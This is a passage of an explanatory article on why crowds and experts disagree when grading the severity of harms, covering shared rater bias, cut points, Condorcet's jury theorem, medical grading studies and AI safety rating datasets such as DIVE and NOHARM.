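Raters can also put their cut points in different places from experts. Raters who correctly perceive a severe item as 3, but call nothing below 3.5 severe, will grade it too low. So will raters who perceive it as 2 and have their cut point at 2.5. We can't tell from the grades alone which happened, so "bias" here covers both. But raters who misperceive severity need to learn what to look for, while those with misplaced cut points need to learn where each grade begins.

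### What averaging removes

The expected squared error of the mean of *n* raters is

bias² + variance × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

where *r* is the correlation between any two raters' errors. The second term comes from adding up all *n*² pairings of raters. Each rater paired with themselves contributes the full variance, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) pairings of different raters contributes *r* times the variance. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the term in the formula.

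Adding raters shrinks only the (1 − *r*)/*n* term, where *n* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between their errors. It doesn't change the bias, and it can't reduce the variance below *r* times the variance of a single rater's errors. A shared bias makes raters err in the same direction on every item, or on every item of some kind. Correlated errors change direction from item to item but affect most raters at once, as when glare hides a lesion in one photograph and looks like a lesion in another.

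Suppose experts grade an item 3, but raters perceive it as 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the crowd's mean for this case and for two others that differ in bias or correlation.

| Raters | No bias, independent errors | Bias of −1, independent errors | Bias of −1, errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
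| 10 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

Without bias, averaging the grades of a hundred raters reduces the typical error to a tenth of a grade. With a shared bias of −1 grade, averaging ten raters reduces the error from 1.41 to 1.05, and adding ninety more reduces it only to 1.00. The extra raters make the average very consistent, but it remains a whole grade too low.

Even without a bias, correlated errors limit the value of a large crowd. If the errors of *n* raters correlate at *r*, their average is about as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent raters, which can never exceed 1/*r*. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that twelve evaluators whose lasting preferences correlate at 0.9 average out those preferences about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Even at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to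 about ten independent ones, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

Recruiting different kinds of people may help more than recruiting many of the same kind. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others, because their errors are most likely to offset the crowd's. But a few such people can't outweigh a large biased majority if everyone's rating counts equally. For example, adding one unbiased specialist to ten raters who each have a bias of −1 only reduces the average bias to −0.91.

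### One crowd, three yes-or-no questions

The cut points divide a four-grade scale into three yes-or-no questions. For the severe item in the example, the right answer to all three is yes. If the raters' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, they do as follows:

| Question | One rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 31 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any harm? (cut at 0.5) | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
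| Is it at least moderate? (cut at 1.5) | 69% | 91% | 99% |
| Is it severe? (cut at 2.5) | 31% | 9% | 1% |

The raters in every row are equally skilled and are looking at the same item. Adding more of them makes the crowd almost always right on the first question but almost always wrong on the last.

This follows from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it applies to majority votes between two options when voters' errors are independent and all voters have the same chance of being right, which must be above one half. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter's chance is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

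When errors are symmetrical, as in the example, a rater is more likely than not to be right whenever the average perceived severity is on the same side of the cut point as the true severity. If raters perceive the item as 2 on average instead of 3, it stays on the correct side of the cut points at 0.5 and 1.5 but falls on the wrong side of the one at 2.5.

Changing the aggregation rule doesn't solve the problem. In the example, 7 per cent of raters answer "none", 24 per cent "mild", 38 per cent "moderate" and 31 per cent "severe". As the crowd grows, the most common grade, the median and the rounded mean all converge on "moderate".

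In the model, groups can also get detection wrong. If experts grade an item as mild and raters perceive it as 0 on average, only 31 per cent of individuals detect the harm, so the majority vote of a large group will almost certainly miss it. This may be why Mitry and colleagues' crowds called some subtly abnormal eyes normal. The model can also explain their glaucoma result if workers' cut point for "abnormal" was so low that most healthy optic discs exceeded it.

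Raters can score worse at grading harm than at detecting it even if they have no special difficulty with severity. Suppose they perceive everything one grade too low, except harmless items, which can't go any lower. They call mild items harmless, moderate items mild and severe items moderate. They get three of the four grades wrong, but they get the yes-or-no label wrong only for mild items. The crowd will therefore look good at detection but bad at grading if the dataset has few mild items, and bad at both if most items are mild.

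Conversely, a bias changes no grades if it moves no item across a cut point. Della Mea and colleagues report that their workers overestimated the number of unstained nuclei by about 3 per cent, probably because they counted normal cells that should have been excluded. This makes a tumour seem less stained than it is, but the crowd still put all 13 images on the correct side of a cut-off of 15 per cent stained nuclei.

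### Working alone does not make errors independent

Crowd workers usually label items alone, but this does not guarantee that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that it does. People who never influence one another can still make the same errors because they have the same evidence, language and concepts. Workers who grade a photograph all see the same image, instructions and examples, so whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead others.

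There is good evidence that some items mislead raters more than others. Burrell and Schoenebeck used seven sets of yes-or-no crowd labels to test the common assumption that each worker has a constant chance of being right. In all seven, accuracy depended on which answer was correct. They then split each dataset into two groups by correct answer. In 10 of the 14 groups, some items were harder than others by more than chance would explain, and many workers got the same hard items wrong.

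A more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem assumes that most items lead raters towards the truth but some mislead them. The majority still becomes more reliable as it grows, but its accuracy can't exceed the share of items that don't mislead people. For example, suppose individuals are right 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of the items and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. Overall, one rater is right 62 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 about 75 per cent. No crowd of any size gets above 80 per cent. On the misleading items, accuracy falls from 30 per cent for one rater to 8 per cent for eleven, even though the overall average improves.

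This ceiling appears only when a shared cause makes most raters wrong about an item. According to *Odds Law*, majority voting still converges on the truth if the causes that raters share never push the group's accuracy below one half, although the correlation between raters means it takes more voters.

### Lenient raters are a different problem

Some people grade everything high, others grade everything low, and some use only the ends of the scale. These habits also cause errors, but they differ from person to person, so lenient and harsh raters partly cancel out. In the formula, these errors are part of the variance. A bias that raters share remains after their individual habits have cancelled.

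Differences in how raters use the scale can still bias a dataset if the same few people label all of it. If raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.6 grades, the average leniency of three raters typically differs from the population's by about 0.35 grades, and that offset affects every label they produce. Researchers can estimate and subtract each rater's leniency if they know who gave which grade. Asking the same person to grade an item twice reduces random variation between occasions but not the offset, because the person brings the same habits to both answers.

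The possible sources of error in severity grades can be hard to separate, as the labels in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) show. Five experienced Mechanical Turk workers graded each of 106,618 Instagram comments as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. Agreement (alpha) was 0.32 on the full scale. The researchers then selected 9,553 comments that most workers considered cyberbullying and that had a clear most common severity. For these, alpha among the three severity levels was 0.19, and all five workers gave the same grade to only 4.1 per cent. Part of the fall in alpha is expected, because removing the many harmless comments narrows the range of severity.

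The workers had a written rubric with examples, so vague instructions are not an obvious explanation for their disagreement. Some workers may have graded more harshly than others, or they may have found the comments ambiguous. The dataset lists how many workers chose each grade but not which worker gave it, so nobody can correct for leniency. Because the grades vary so much, more raters per comment would make the labels more stable, but the dataset has no specialist grades for checking whether the labels would also be more accurate.

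High agreement between raters wouldn't show that a severity grade is correct, because an error that two raters share doesn't appear in the difference between their grades. Arbuzov recommends testing raters on cases whose correct answers are known. The argument about shared errors comes from a theoretical model, and Arbuzov has not estimated how large shared biases are in any real panel.

### Where could a shared bias come from?

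Specialists can share a bias when they make graded judgements. In *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, 40 radiologists estimated what percentage of a lung was diseased in 18 artificial images. The researchers made all the images from the same scan by marking diseased areas of nine sizes. They drew each size once in a shape whose area is easy to judge and once in a shape that theories of perception predict people will overestimate. On average, the radiologists' estimates were accurate to within about 1 percentage point for the easy shapes but about 10 points too high for the others. The overestimate tended to be larger when more of the lung was diseased.

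The researchers drew the diseased areas themselves, so they knew the right answers, and the error can't be a fault in the reference. Averaging estimates from 400 radiologists instead of 40 would have measured the overestimate more precisely without reducing it.

For untrained raters, four explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported explanation is that raters don't know which signs matter. Some of Brady and colleagues' workers mistook normal vessels for disease, and workers in the later glaucoma study by Wang, Mudie and colleagues classified more eyes correctly after proper training. Both results concern detection, however. Workers may give severe eyes too low a grade because they don't know what new blood vessels mean, but this is only a reasonable guess. A direct test would teach one group of workers how much each lesion counts towards the grade,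 give another group only general grading practice, and compare their errors on severe eyes.

**Raters may not know a harm's consequences.** This conjecture might explain why ordinary users in Scheuerman and colleagues' interviews ranked content that promotes self-injury as less severe than industry experts did, but the researchers did not test whether telling users about its effects would change their rankings.

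In some studies, raters seldom use the ends of the severity scale, but the cause is uncertain. Brady and colleagues' workers tended to call every abnormal eye moderate, and in Ketel and colleagues' study of oesophageal surgery, the crowd's scores covered a much narrower range than the specialists'. Raters may avoid the ends of a scale out of habit. They may also be guessing sensibly, since someone who can't tell whether an eye is mild, moderate or severe can answer "moderate" and never be more than one grade off. In that case, urging people to use the whole scale would only spread out their guesses.

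Crowds sometimes agree on the top grade. In Bisharat and colleagues' data, all five workers chose "severe" for 79 comments, or 16 per cent of those for which it was the most common grade. The workers were unanimous on only 2 per cent of the comments for which "mild" was the most common grade.

**Raters may see too few of the worst cases.** Experiments show that the mix of cases shifts where people draw the line between yes and no, though not always in the same direction. In practice, the mix varies greatly. Cancer might be present in 0.5 per cent of the images in a breast screening programme, as *How one block of trials influences the next* notes, and in far more of the images from patients flagged by a first screening.

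When something is rare, people often become more reluctant to report it and so miss more cases, but they can also become more willing to report it. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. After blue dots became rare, they started to call some purple dots blue. The introduction to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* suggests that feedback partly determines which effect occurs.

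Novices and experts may even move their cut points in opposite directions. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. The evidence for this difference was modest (*p* = 0.04). The fracture rate did not affect either group's ability to tell a fractured hip from an intact one, so the change was in their cut points.

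It is an open question whether the cut points between severity grades move in the same way, and in which direction. Raters who rarely see extreme content might grade too low because they save the top grade for something worse, or too high because they widen "severe" to include moderate cases, like the people who called purple dots blue. Showing raters some severe cases is not enough to correct this, because Brady and colleagues' workers had severe examples beside every photograph and still graded half of the severe eyes too low.

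### Does a higher score from the crowd mean greater harm?

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) applies a more flexible version of the cut-point model to AI safety ratings. This version also assumes that each item has an underlying severity, which each rater perceives in their own way. A rater who perceives greater severity must be at least as likely to give a high score, but raters don't need to share a scale, and their errors don't need to follow a particular distribution. The paper then tests how well raters' scores respond to severity in two ways.

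One test takes all the items that received a given score and calculates what share of them a reference marks as unsafe. That share should rise with every step up the scale, and the "monotonic precision area" summarizes the increases as a number from 0 to 1. The other test, the "weighted recall area", is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is the same as AUC, but without the half credit that AUC gives for ties.

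Mishra and colleagues mainly use the DIVE ratings of AI-generated images. Crowd raters scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and five trained raters labelled it safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. On average, about four of the five trained raters agreed. Mishra and colleagues divided the crowd by ethnicity, age and gender and used each group's most common score for each image.

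Measured against the trained raters, the Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first test but about as well as the others on the second. For sexual images, for instance, Latinx raters had a monotonic precision area of 0.34, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for the other four ethnic groups, and a weighted recall area of 0.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.66. The two groups therefore separated safe from unsafe images about as well as everyone else, but a one-point increase in their scores was a less reliable sign that the trained raters would object. For example, the share of unsafe images did not rise steadily across East Asian raters' scores of 1, 2 and 3.

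Black groups had the lowest values on both tests when the reference was the rest of the crowd, but not when it was the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement does. A group's "bias" in the formula is also a difference from a chosen reference, and a group can seem unresponsive to severity because the reference misses something the group's members notice.

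The researchers also analysed toxicity scores for 107,620 online comments, using other crowd raters' scores as the only reference. Groups for whom religion was important did worse on the first test, and raters aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results.

When one group gives higher scores than another, its members may perceive more harm, use high numbers more readily, or both. In *Whose View of Safety?*, DIVE's raters rated how harmful they found an image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. Demographic background significantly affected the first rating.

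The first test doesn't fully separate the two. Suppose a rater gives every safe image a 0 and every unsafe image a 4. Calculating from the test's published definition gives this rater a perfect weighted recall area of 1 but a monotonic precision area of only about 0.17, because unused scores add nothing to it. A low monotonic precision area can therefore mean that a rater orders severity poorly or that they use few of the available scores.

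The larger limitation is that the trained raters gave only yes-or-no labels, so the study can't show whether crowds and experts give the same grades. Suppose a crowd gives safe images a 0 or 1 and assigns 2, 3 or 4 to unsafe images at random. If the trained raters agree with the crowd about which images are unsafe, the crowd gets a perfect result on both tests even though it can't grade how severe a harm is.

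If trained raters differ in strictness, their labels carry some information about degree, because worse images are unsafe by more people's standards. In one of Mishra and colleagues' simulations, the experts varied in strictness, and raters gave random scores to the more severe items and 0 to everything else. The monotonic precision area fell considerably, while AUC and similar measures hardly changed. The first test can therefore expose some crowds that detect harm without grading it. In another simulation, some scores were systematically too low, and the second test detected the error but the first barely did. A dataset builder could not use either measure to determine whether an image that the crowd scored 2 should have been a 3.

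### What would count against this account?

If crowds grade severity badly because raters share a bias, adding raters should reduce the error only up to a point. If the error kept falling towards zero, the shared-bias explanation would be wrong. The raters would merely be noisy, and the remedy would be to hire more of them.

Researchers can test this with a modest number of ratings, because the formula's expected squared error forms a straight line when plotted against 1/*n*. They can measure the error for small groups and extend the line to 1/*n* = 0, which represents an infinitely large crowd. In the worked example, the squared error is 2.0 for one rater and 1.1 for ten, so the line reaches 1.0 at 1/*n* = 0. If the raters were unbiased and independent, it would reach zero. Researchers should do this separately for each grade and report whether the crowd grades too high or too low, because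 a crowd that grades mild items too high and severe items too low can have no bias on average.

Existing studies fit the prediction but don't test it properly. Brady and colleagues' AUC levelled off at 0.57 for the mild eye and 0.73 for the severe one, but they had one photograph per grade, and AUC doesn't measure the size of an error. Mitry and colleagues' 2013 study of retinal photographs found no simple relationship between the number of gradings and accuracy, but their workers only judged whether eyes were normal. In Reverse the Odds, collecting many more ratings per tumour core barely raised the correlation with experts. This suggests that little random error was left to remove, but a bias that shifts every score equally doesn't affect a correlation.

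An error that levels off above zero as more raters join would not prove that the crowd is biased. The squared error is measured against the experts' grades, so random mistakes in those grades add to it. If those mistakes have a variance of 0.5, even a crowd that always gives the correct grade will seem to have a typical error of 0.71 grades (the square root of 0.5), however many raters it has.

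## How far do experts agree with one another on severity?

Random mistakes in expert grades also put a ceiling on how well a crowd can score. Suppose two experts' grades correlate at 0.5 because half the variance in each expert's grades is independent random error. Even a crowd that perceived severity perfectly would then correlate with a single expert at only 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging several experts raises the ceiling. The reliability of the average of *k* experts is

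*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between any two of them, and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability. For three experts whose grades correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. When a dataset has only one expert label per item, as the DICES chatbot conversations do, nobody can calculate the ceiling.

Agreement on exact grades has a similar limit. If the reference is wrong about a fifth of the items, a crowd that makes no mistakes will match it only 80 per cent of the time. A crowd can score above these limits by making the same mistakes as the experts, but then its score overstates its accuracy.

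### What a vote of three specialists missed

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists independently grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-grade scale, from none to proliferative. The specialists then adjudicated each disagreement by discussing the photograph until they settled on one grade. The table compares their original majority vote with the adjudicated grade.

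| Adjudicated grade | Photographs | Vote was lower | Vote was the same | Vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | – | 1,469 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 58 | 62 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 25 | 118 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 1 | 15 | – |

The vote matched the adjudicated grade for 94 per cent of the photographs, with a weighted kappa of 0.91, but most of the eyes were healthy. Of the 210 eyes with moderate or worse disease, the vote graded 25 (11.9 per cent) below moderate. The individual specialists missed between 18 and 26 per cent of these eyes. One specialist had the same kappa as the vote but missed one and a half times as many, so graders with the same high weighted kappa can differ in ways that matter to patients.

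Adjudication raised 97 grades and lowered 16, so voting can understate severity even when all the voters are specialists. In 80 of the 97 cases, though, the vote had been for no disease. Voting missed 24 per cent of all diseased eyes, but it gave the adjudicated grade to 91 per cent of those it detected. These specialists had more trouble noticing mild disease than grading the disease they noticed, whereas Brady and colleagues found the reverse with untrained workers.

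The mistakes of a second panel, three ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs, suggest why. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. The most common reason, in 36 per cent of these cases, was a missed microaneurysm, which may be only a dot in the photograph. Majority voting tends to miss signs that are easy to overlook. If each of three graders has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a dot, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will notice it, but only a 35 per cent chance that a majority will. In a discussion, a grader who saw the dot can point it out to the others.

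Discussion also removed false alarms. Dust and lens artefacts that resemble lesions caused a fifth of the differences, and in these cases the adjudicated grade was usually the lower one. Other disagreements were about the boundary between grades, such as whether an eye with many haemorrhages is moderate or severe. The specialists resolved many of these by agreeing on more precise definitions than doctors typically use in practice, so the adjudicated grades depend partly on rules that these three people worked out among themselves.

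The kappa of 0.91 is somewhat generous, because the same three specialists produced both sets of grades. They also discussed only the photographs they had disagreed about, so they did not catch lesions that all three had overlooked. The ophthalmologists' vote had a kappa of 0.87 with the adjudicated grades and missed 16 per cent of moderate or worse cases.

A weak reference can hide improvements in whatever it is used to test. When Krause and colleagues gave an AI model sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the adjudicated grades, but by only about one percentage point measured against the vote. With sharper images, the model could probably detect tiny lesions that most of the voting experts had missed, and scoring it against the vote counted these correct findings as errors. A crowd that spotted such lesions would be marked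 wrong in the same way.

Unreliable expert grades still don't explain well why Brady and colleagues' crowd graded only four of 12 diseased eyes (33%) correctly. The specialists' vote matched the adjudicated grade for 231 of 335 diseased eyes (69%), and most of its errors were diseased eyes graded as healthy, a mistake Brady's crowd never made. The photographs and scales were different, but the gap between 33% and 69% is large.

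### Same order, different cut points

Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of premature babies in which the blood vessels of the retina grow abnormally, and it can cause blindness. Doctors decide whether to treat it partly by how wide and twisted the vessels at the back of the eye look. They grade this appearance as normal, pre-plus or plus disease.

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), six experts, each with at least ten years' experience of the disease, graded 34 images. The average weighted kappa between experts was 0.27, and the lowest was 0.06. The experts also compared the images in pairs, and each expert's comparisons were converted into a ranking from least to most severe. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.74. The experts therefore agreed far more on which images showed worse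 disease than on which grade to give each image, although part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.84 arises because kappa and correlation are different measures.

Experts can agree on the order of severity and still assign different grades. Suppose two experts rank ten eyes in the same order, from 1 (least severe) to 10 (most severe). One grades eyes 4 to 7 as pre-plus and 8 to 10 as plus, while the other grades eyes 2 to 4 as pre-plus and 5 to 10 as plus. They give the same grade to only five of the ten eyes.

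In a companion paper with the same main title, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found this pattern in the grades of eight experts. Each expert had their own consistent cut-offs, along the range of severity, between normal and pre-plus and between pre-plus and plus. A statistical model that used only the identities of the image and the expert accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores in one set of images and 66 per cent in another. Much of the apparent unreliability therefore came from stable differences between experts.

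Agreement between the same eight experts and a reference diagnosis ranged from 80 to 94 per cent on a set of 100 images, but from 29 to 79 per cent on the set of 34, which presumably had a larger share of borderline eyes. A figure for expert reliability therefore applies only to the mix of cases it was measured on, as does a figure for a crowd's accuracy.

Expert cut points can also move over time. A third paper called *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Moleta, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) compared how experts graded the same 34 images in 2007 and in 2016. The two groups ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, but 30 of the 34 had a higher average grade in 2016. A crowd that matched the 2007 experts would therefore have seemed to underrate the disease by the 2016 experts' standard.

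Cut points may differ between countries too. The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026) describes a study of all 15 ophthalmologists who make treatment decisions for retinopathy of prematurity in Norway. They agreed well about eyes at either end of the scale and less well about borderline ones. On average, they graded fewer eyes as pre-plus or plus than an American reference did. Measuring only how well the Norwegians agreed with one another would not have revealed this difference.

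The Norwegian study also found that stricter or looser grading doesn't necessarily lead to different treatment. One region had treated more babies than known risk factors could explain, yet its doctors were, if anything, less ready to diagnose plus disease. The participants knew about the regional difference in treatment beforehand, which may have influenced their grading.

Giving every expert the same measurement is one way to bring their cut points closer together. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis* (Coyner, Young and colleagues, 2024), eleven experts' diagnoses improved when they could see a severity score calculated by an AI model.

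### What does 95.5 per cent agreement mean?

Grading an AI system's medical advice means predicting what would happen to a patient who followed it, whereas a doctor grading eye disease can see the disease itself.

For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for medical AI, the researchers took 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale that covers both whether to take it and how much harm the wrong choice could do:

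| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Taking the action could cause severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain |
| 7, 8, 9 | Leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm |

Wu and colleagues report 95.5 per cent concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, and 84 per cent "perfect or near-perfect" concordance. Both figures measure how close together the three physicians' ratings are on the same scale. They do not separate agreement on whether an action is harmful from agreement on how harmful it is. Ratings are concordant if they fall within a three-point span, so 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. Ratings are near-perfect if two are identical and the third is one point away.

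If three physicians all agreed that a doctor should take an action, then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, they would be concordant every time, and perfectly or near-perfectly concordant 56 per cent of the time. The reported 84 per cent is well above that, which suggests some real agreement about severity. It's hard to say how much, because chance agreement would be higher if one grade were much more common than the others. Neither figure shows how often all three physicians chose the same grade.

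The rule for combining the ratings also tends to lower the severity label. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one tier, for example to moderate. If each physician independently had an 80 per cent chance of recognising a severe harm, only 51 per cent of severe harms would be labelled severe. The benchmark's scoring gives a moderate harm a third of the weight of a severe one.

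Wu and colleagues chose this rule because they consider ratings of severe harm noisy and did not want a single physician's judgement to drive the results. They report potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the AI model. These rates would have been the same or higher if a severe label had needed only two votes out of three.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

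Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that language models had given to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored eight aspects of each reply from 1 to 5, including correctness, empathy and how severe the harm could be if the user followed it. They first spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together.

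The intraclass correlation, here the share of variation in individual ratings that comes from real differences between replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30 for the eight aspects, and 0.19 for severity of harm. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the severity figure to 0.41. By the formula for averaged experts, reaching 0.8 would take 18 psychiatrists. A crowd that judged harm perfectly would correlate at only about 0.64 with the average of these three. The true limit is probably a little higher, because the intraclass correlation also counts consistent differences in strictness as disagreement, and these don't affect an ordinary correlation.

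These figures may understate how well the psychiatrists can judge harm. On the printed scale, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The three average ratings were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, so most replies were close to harmless. Raters can hardly agree on such small differences, as with the trainee surgeons in Laverty and colleagues' study. The same psychiatrists might have agreed much better on replies that ranged from helpful to lethal.

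In Jafari and colleagues' study, ratings of replies that might support suicidal thoughts were on average 0.598 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.461 points for replies about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is probably real (*p* = 0.02) but small on a five-point scale. The paper stresses that disagreement was greatest for replies about suicide and self-harm, but it was marginally greater for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602 points. These figures combine all eight aspects, so they don't show that suicide replies were especially hard to grade for severity.

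In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The first looked for direct harm before anything else, the second cared most about whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and the third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. These differences showed most in the rating for whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. The first thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Of the replies the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave 96 per cent a 2.

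The evidence that these priorities also explain the harm ratings is weaker. Jafari and colleagues argue that the third psychiatrist was consistently the strictest, finding the replies both less helpful and more harmful than the others did. But they interpret a high harm rating as more harm, while the printed scale defines it as less. If the psychiatrists followed the printed scale, the third was the strictest overall but the most lenient about harm.

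### When a third of cases have no clear grade

In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians graded how urgently people needed care. Urgency is related to severity but also depends on how soon treatment would help. The cases included Reddit posts, messages to doctors and conversations with chatbots. Five physicians from a panel of 20 rated each case on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They could also choose a boundary between two neighbouring levels.

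Linzmayer and colleagues counted a boundary rating as full agreement with either of its neighbours. Even with this allowance, alpha for the 667 cases was 0.545, below the minimum of 0.667 that Krippendorff suggests for even tentative conclusions. The researchers then separated 450 "consensus" cases from 217 "ambiguous" ones. Alpha was 0.863 in the first group and 0.041 in the second, but these figures provide little information about the physicians, because the researchers had sorted the cases by how much the physicians disagreed.

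A case counts as "consensus" here if the squared distance between ratings, averaged over every pair of physicians, is at most 0.75, so the physicians need not be nearly unanimous. If three physicians say that a patient can wait a day or two and two say to go to the emergency department now, the average is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus. On a test that uses only the panel's final label, the answer those two physicians gave would be marked wrong.

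Linzmayer and colleagues kept the whole spread of ratings for the ambiguous cases instead of forcing a single answer. An extra physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's median in only six. The researchers also replaced one physician at a time with a language model and checked whether the panel's median changed. The same method would suit crowds, because it would compare them with individual experts on equal terms.

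### Which disagreements can discussion settle?

Researchers can treat disagreement between experts as error and have the experts discuss each case until they agree. They can also treat it as a legitimate difference in professional judgement and keep all the grades. The right choice depends on what the experts disagree about.

A missed microaneurysm is clearly an error, because the lesion is either there or not, and a specialist who overlooked it can look again. Discussion is better than voting in such cases, and if dataset builders skip discussion, some of the errors stay in the reference standard.

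Experts can also disagree because they use different cut points for plus disease, even when they see the same vessels equally well. Three experts who talk until they agree will settle on a cut point, but another three might settle on a different one. A professional body could set a common standard, ideally using evidence about which babies benefit from treatment. Until it does, a crowd that ranks eyes correctly but grades them all a little low is grading much as some experts do.

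Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion can't resolve the psychiatrists' disagreements either. They point out that the psychiatrists had already practised together, that their differences came from clinical philosophy rather than misunderstanding the task, and that there may be no correct answer. They also worry that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of better judgement.

This argument is persuasive on whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI. That is a policy decision, and whoever runs the chatbot can write it into the instructions without any psychiatrist changing their mind. The argument is less convincing on how severe a harm is. Whether a reassuring reply would lead someone to put off treatment is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to check. Experts may disagree about it because they are unsure, not because their values differ.

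The study can't separate these possibilities because it had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so differences between their ratings could reflect either outlook or personal strictness. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted their own earlier ratings, for example by giving the same reply a 3 one week and a 5 the next. Clinical philosophy would be unlikely to explain that kind of inconsistency.

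Researchers could test the worry about conformity by having two panels grade the same items, with members grading individually first and then again after discussion. If discussion corrects mistakes, the panels' final grades should be closer to each other than their original votes were. If it only produces conformity, the members of each panel will agree with one another, but the two panels will remain as far apart as before. Krause and colleagues suggested comparing adjudication panels this way for retinal photographs, and the same design would work for harmful chatbot replies.

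## Can other questions or statistical correction recover a severity scale from non-experts?

Experts on retinopathy of prematurity ranked eyes in much the same order even when they graded them differently. Dataset builders can therefore ask raters which of two items is worse, a method called paired comparison. A harsh rater and a lenient one may agree on this, because the answer doesn't depend on where each draws the line between grades.

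Another approach keeps the ratings and uses a statistical model to estimate how strict each rater is, then corrects for it. Both approaches address habits that vary from person to person but don't remove errors that most raters share, so they work better when more of the crowd's trouble with severity comes from individual habits.

### How choices become scores

Suppose 20 people compare three messages: a mild insult (A), a long string of abuse (B) and a threat of violence (C). Fifteen of them say that B is worse than A, fifteen say that C is worse than B, and eighteen say that C is worse than A. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each item a positive score *s*. The probability that a rater picks item *i* as worse than item *j* is then

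*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Scores of 1 for A, 3 for B and 9 for C fit these votes exactly, because they predict shares of 3/4, 3/4 and 9/10. Real votes rarely fit exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Researchers usually report the logarithms of the scores, here 0, 1.1 and 2.2, which put B halfway between A and C.

Multiplying all three scores by ten would leave every prediction unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes whether the messages are mild, moderate and severe or all severe. The votes give the messages' order and relative distances, but not the boundaries between grades.

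Even the distances are an imperfect measure of severity, because they depend on how often people disagree. If all 20 people had picked C over both A and B, the votes would show that C is the worst but not by how much. A trivial difference that everyone notices can produce a larger distance than a serious one that many people miss.

Comparison also doesn't correct a shared mistake about which item is worse. If 70 per cent of untrained raters think an eye with bright yellow deposits is in a worse state than one with a faint tangle of new vessels, the model will rank the two eyes in the wrong order. More votes will only make that wrong order more certain.

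The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of items, and 60 items make 1,770 pairs. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by showing each rater several items at once, often four, and asking which is most severe and which is least. If a rater picks B as the most severe of A, B, C and D, and C as the least, those two choices order five of the six possible pairs, all but A and D.

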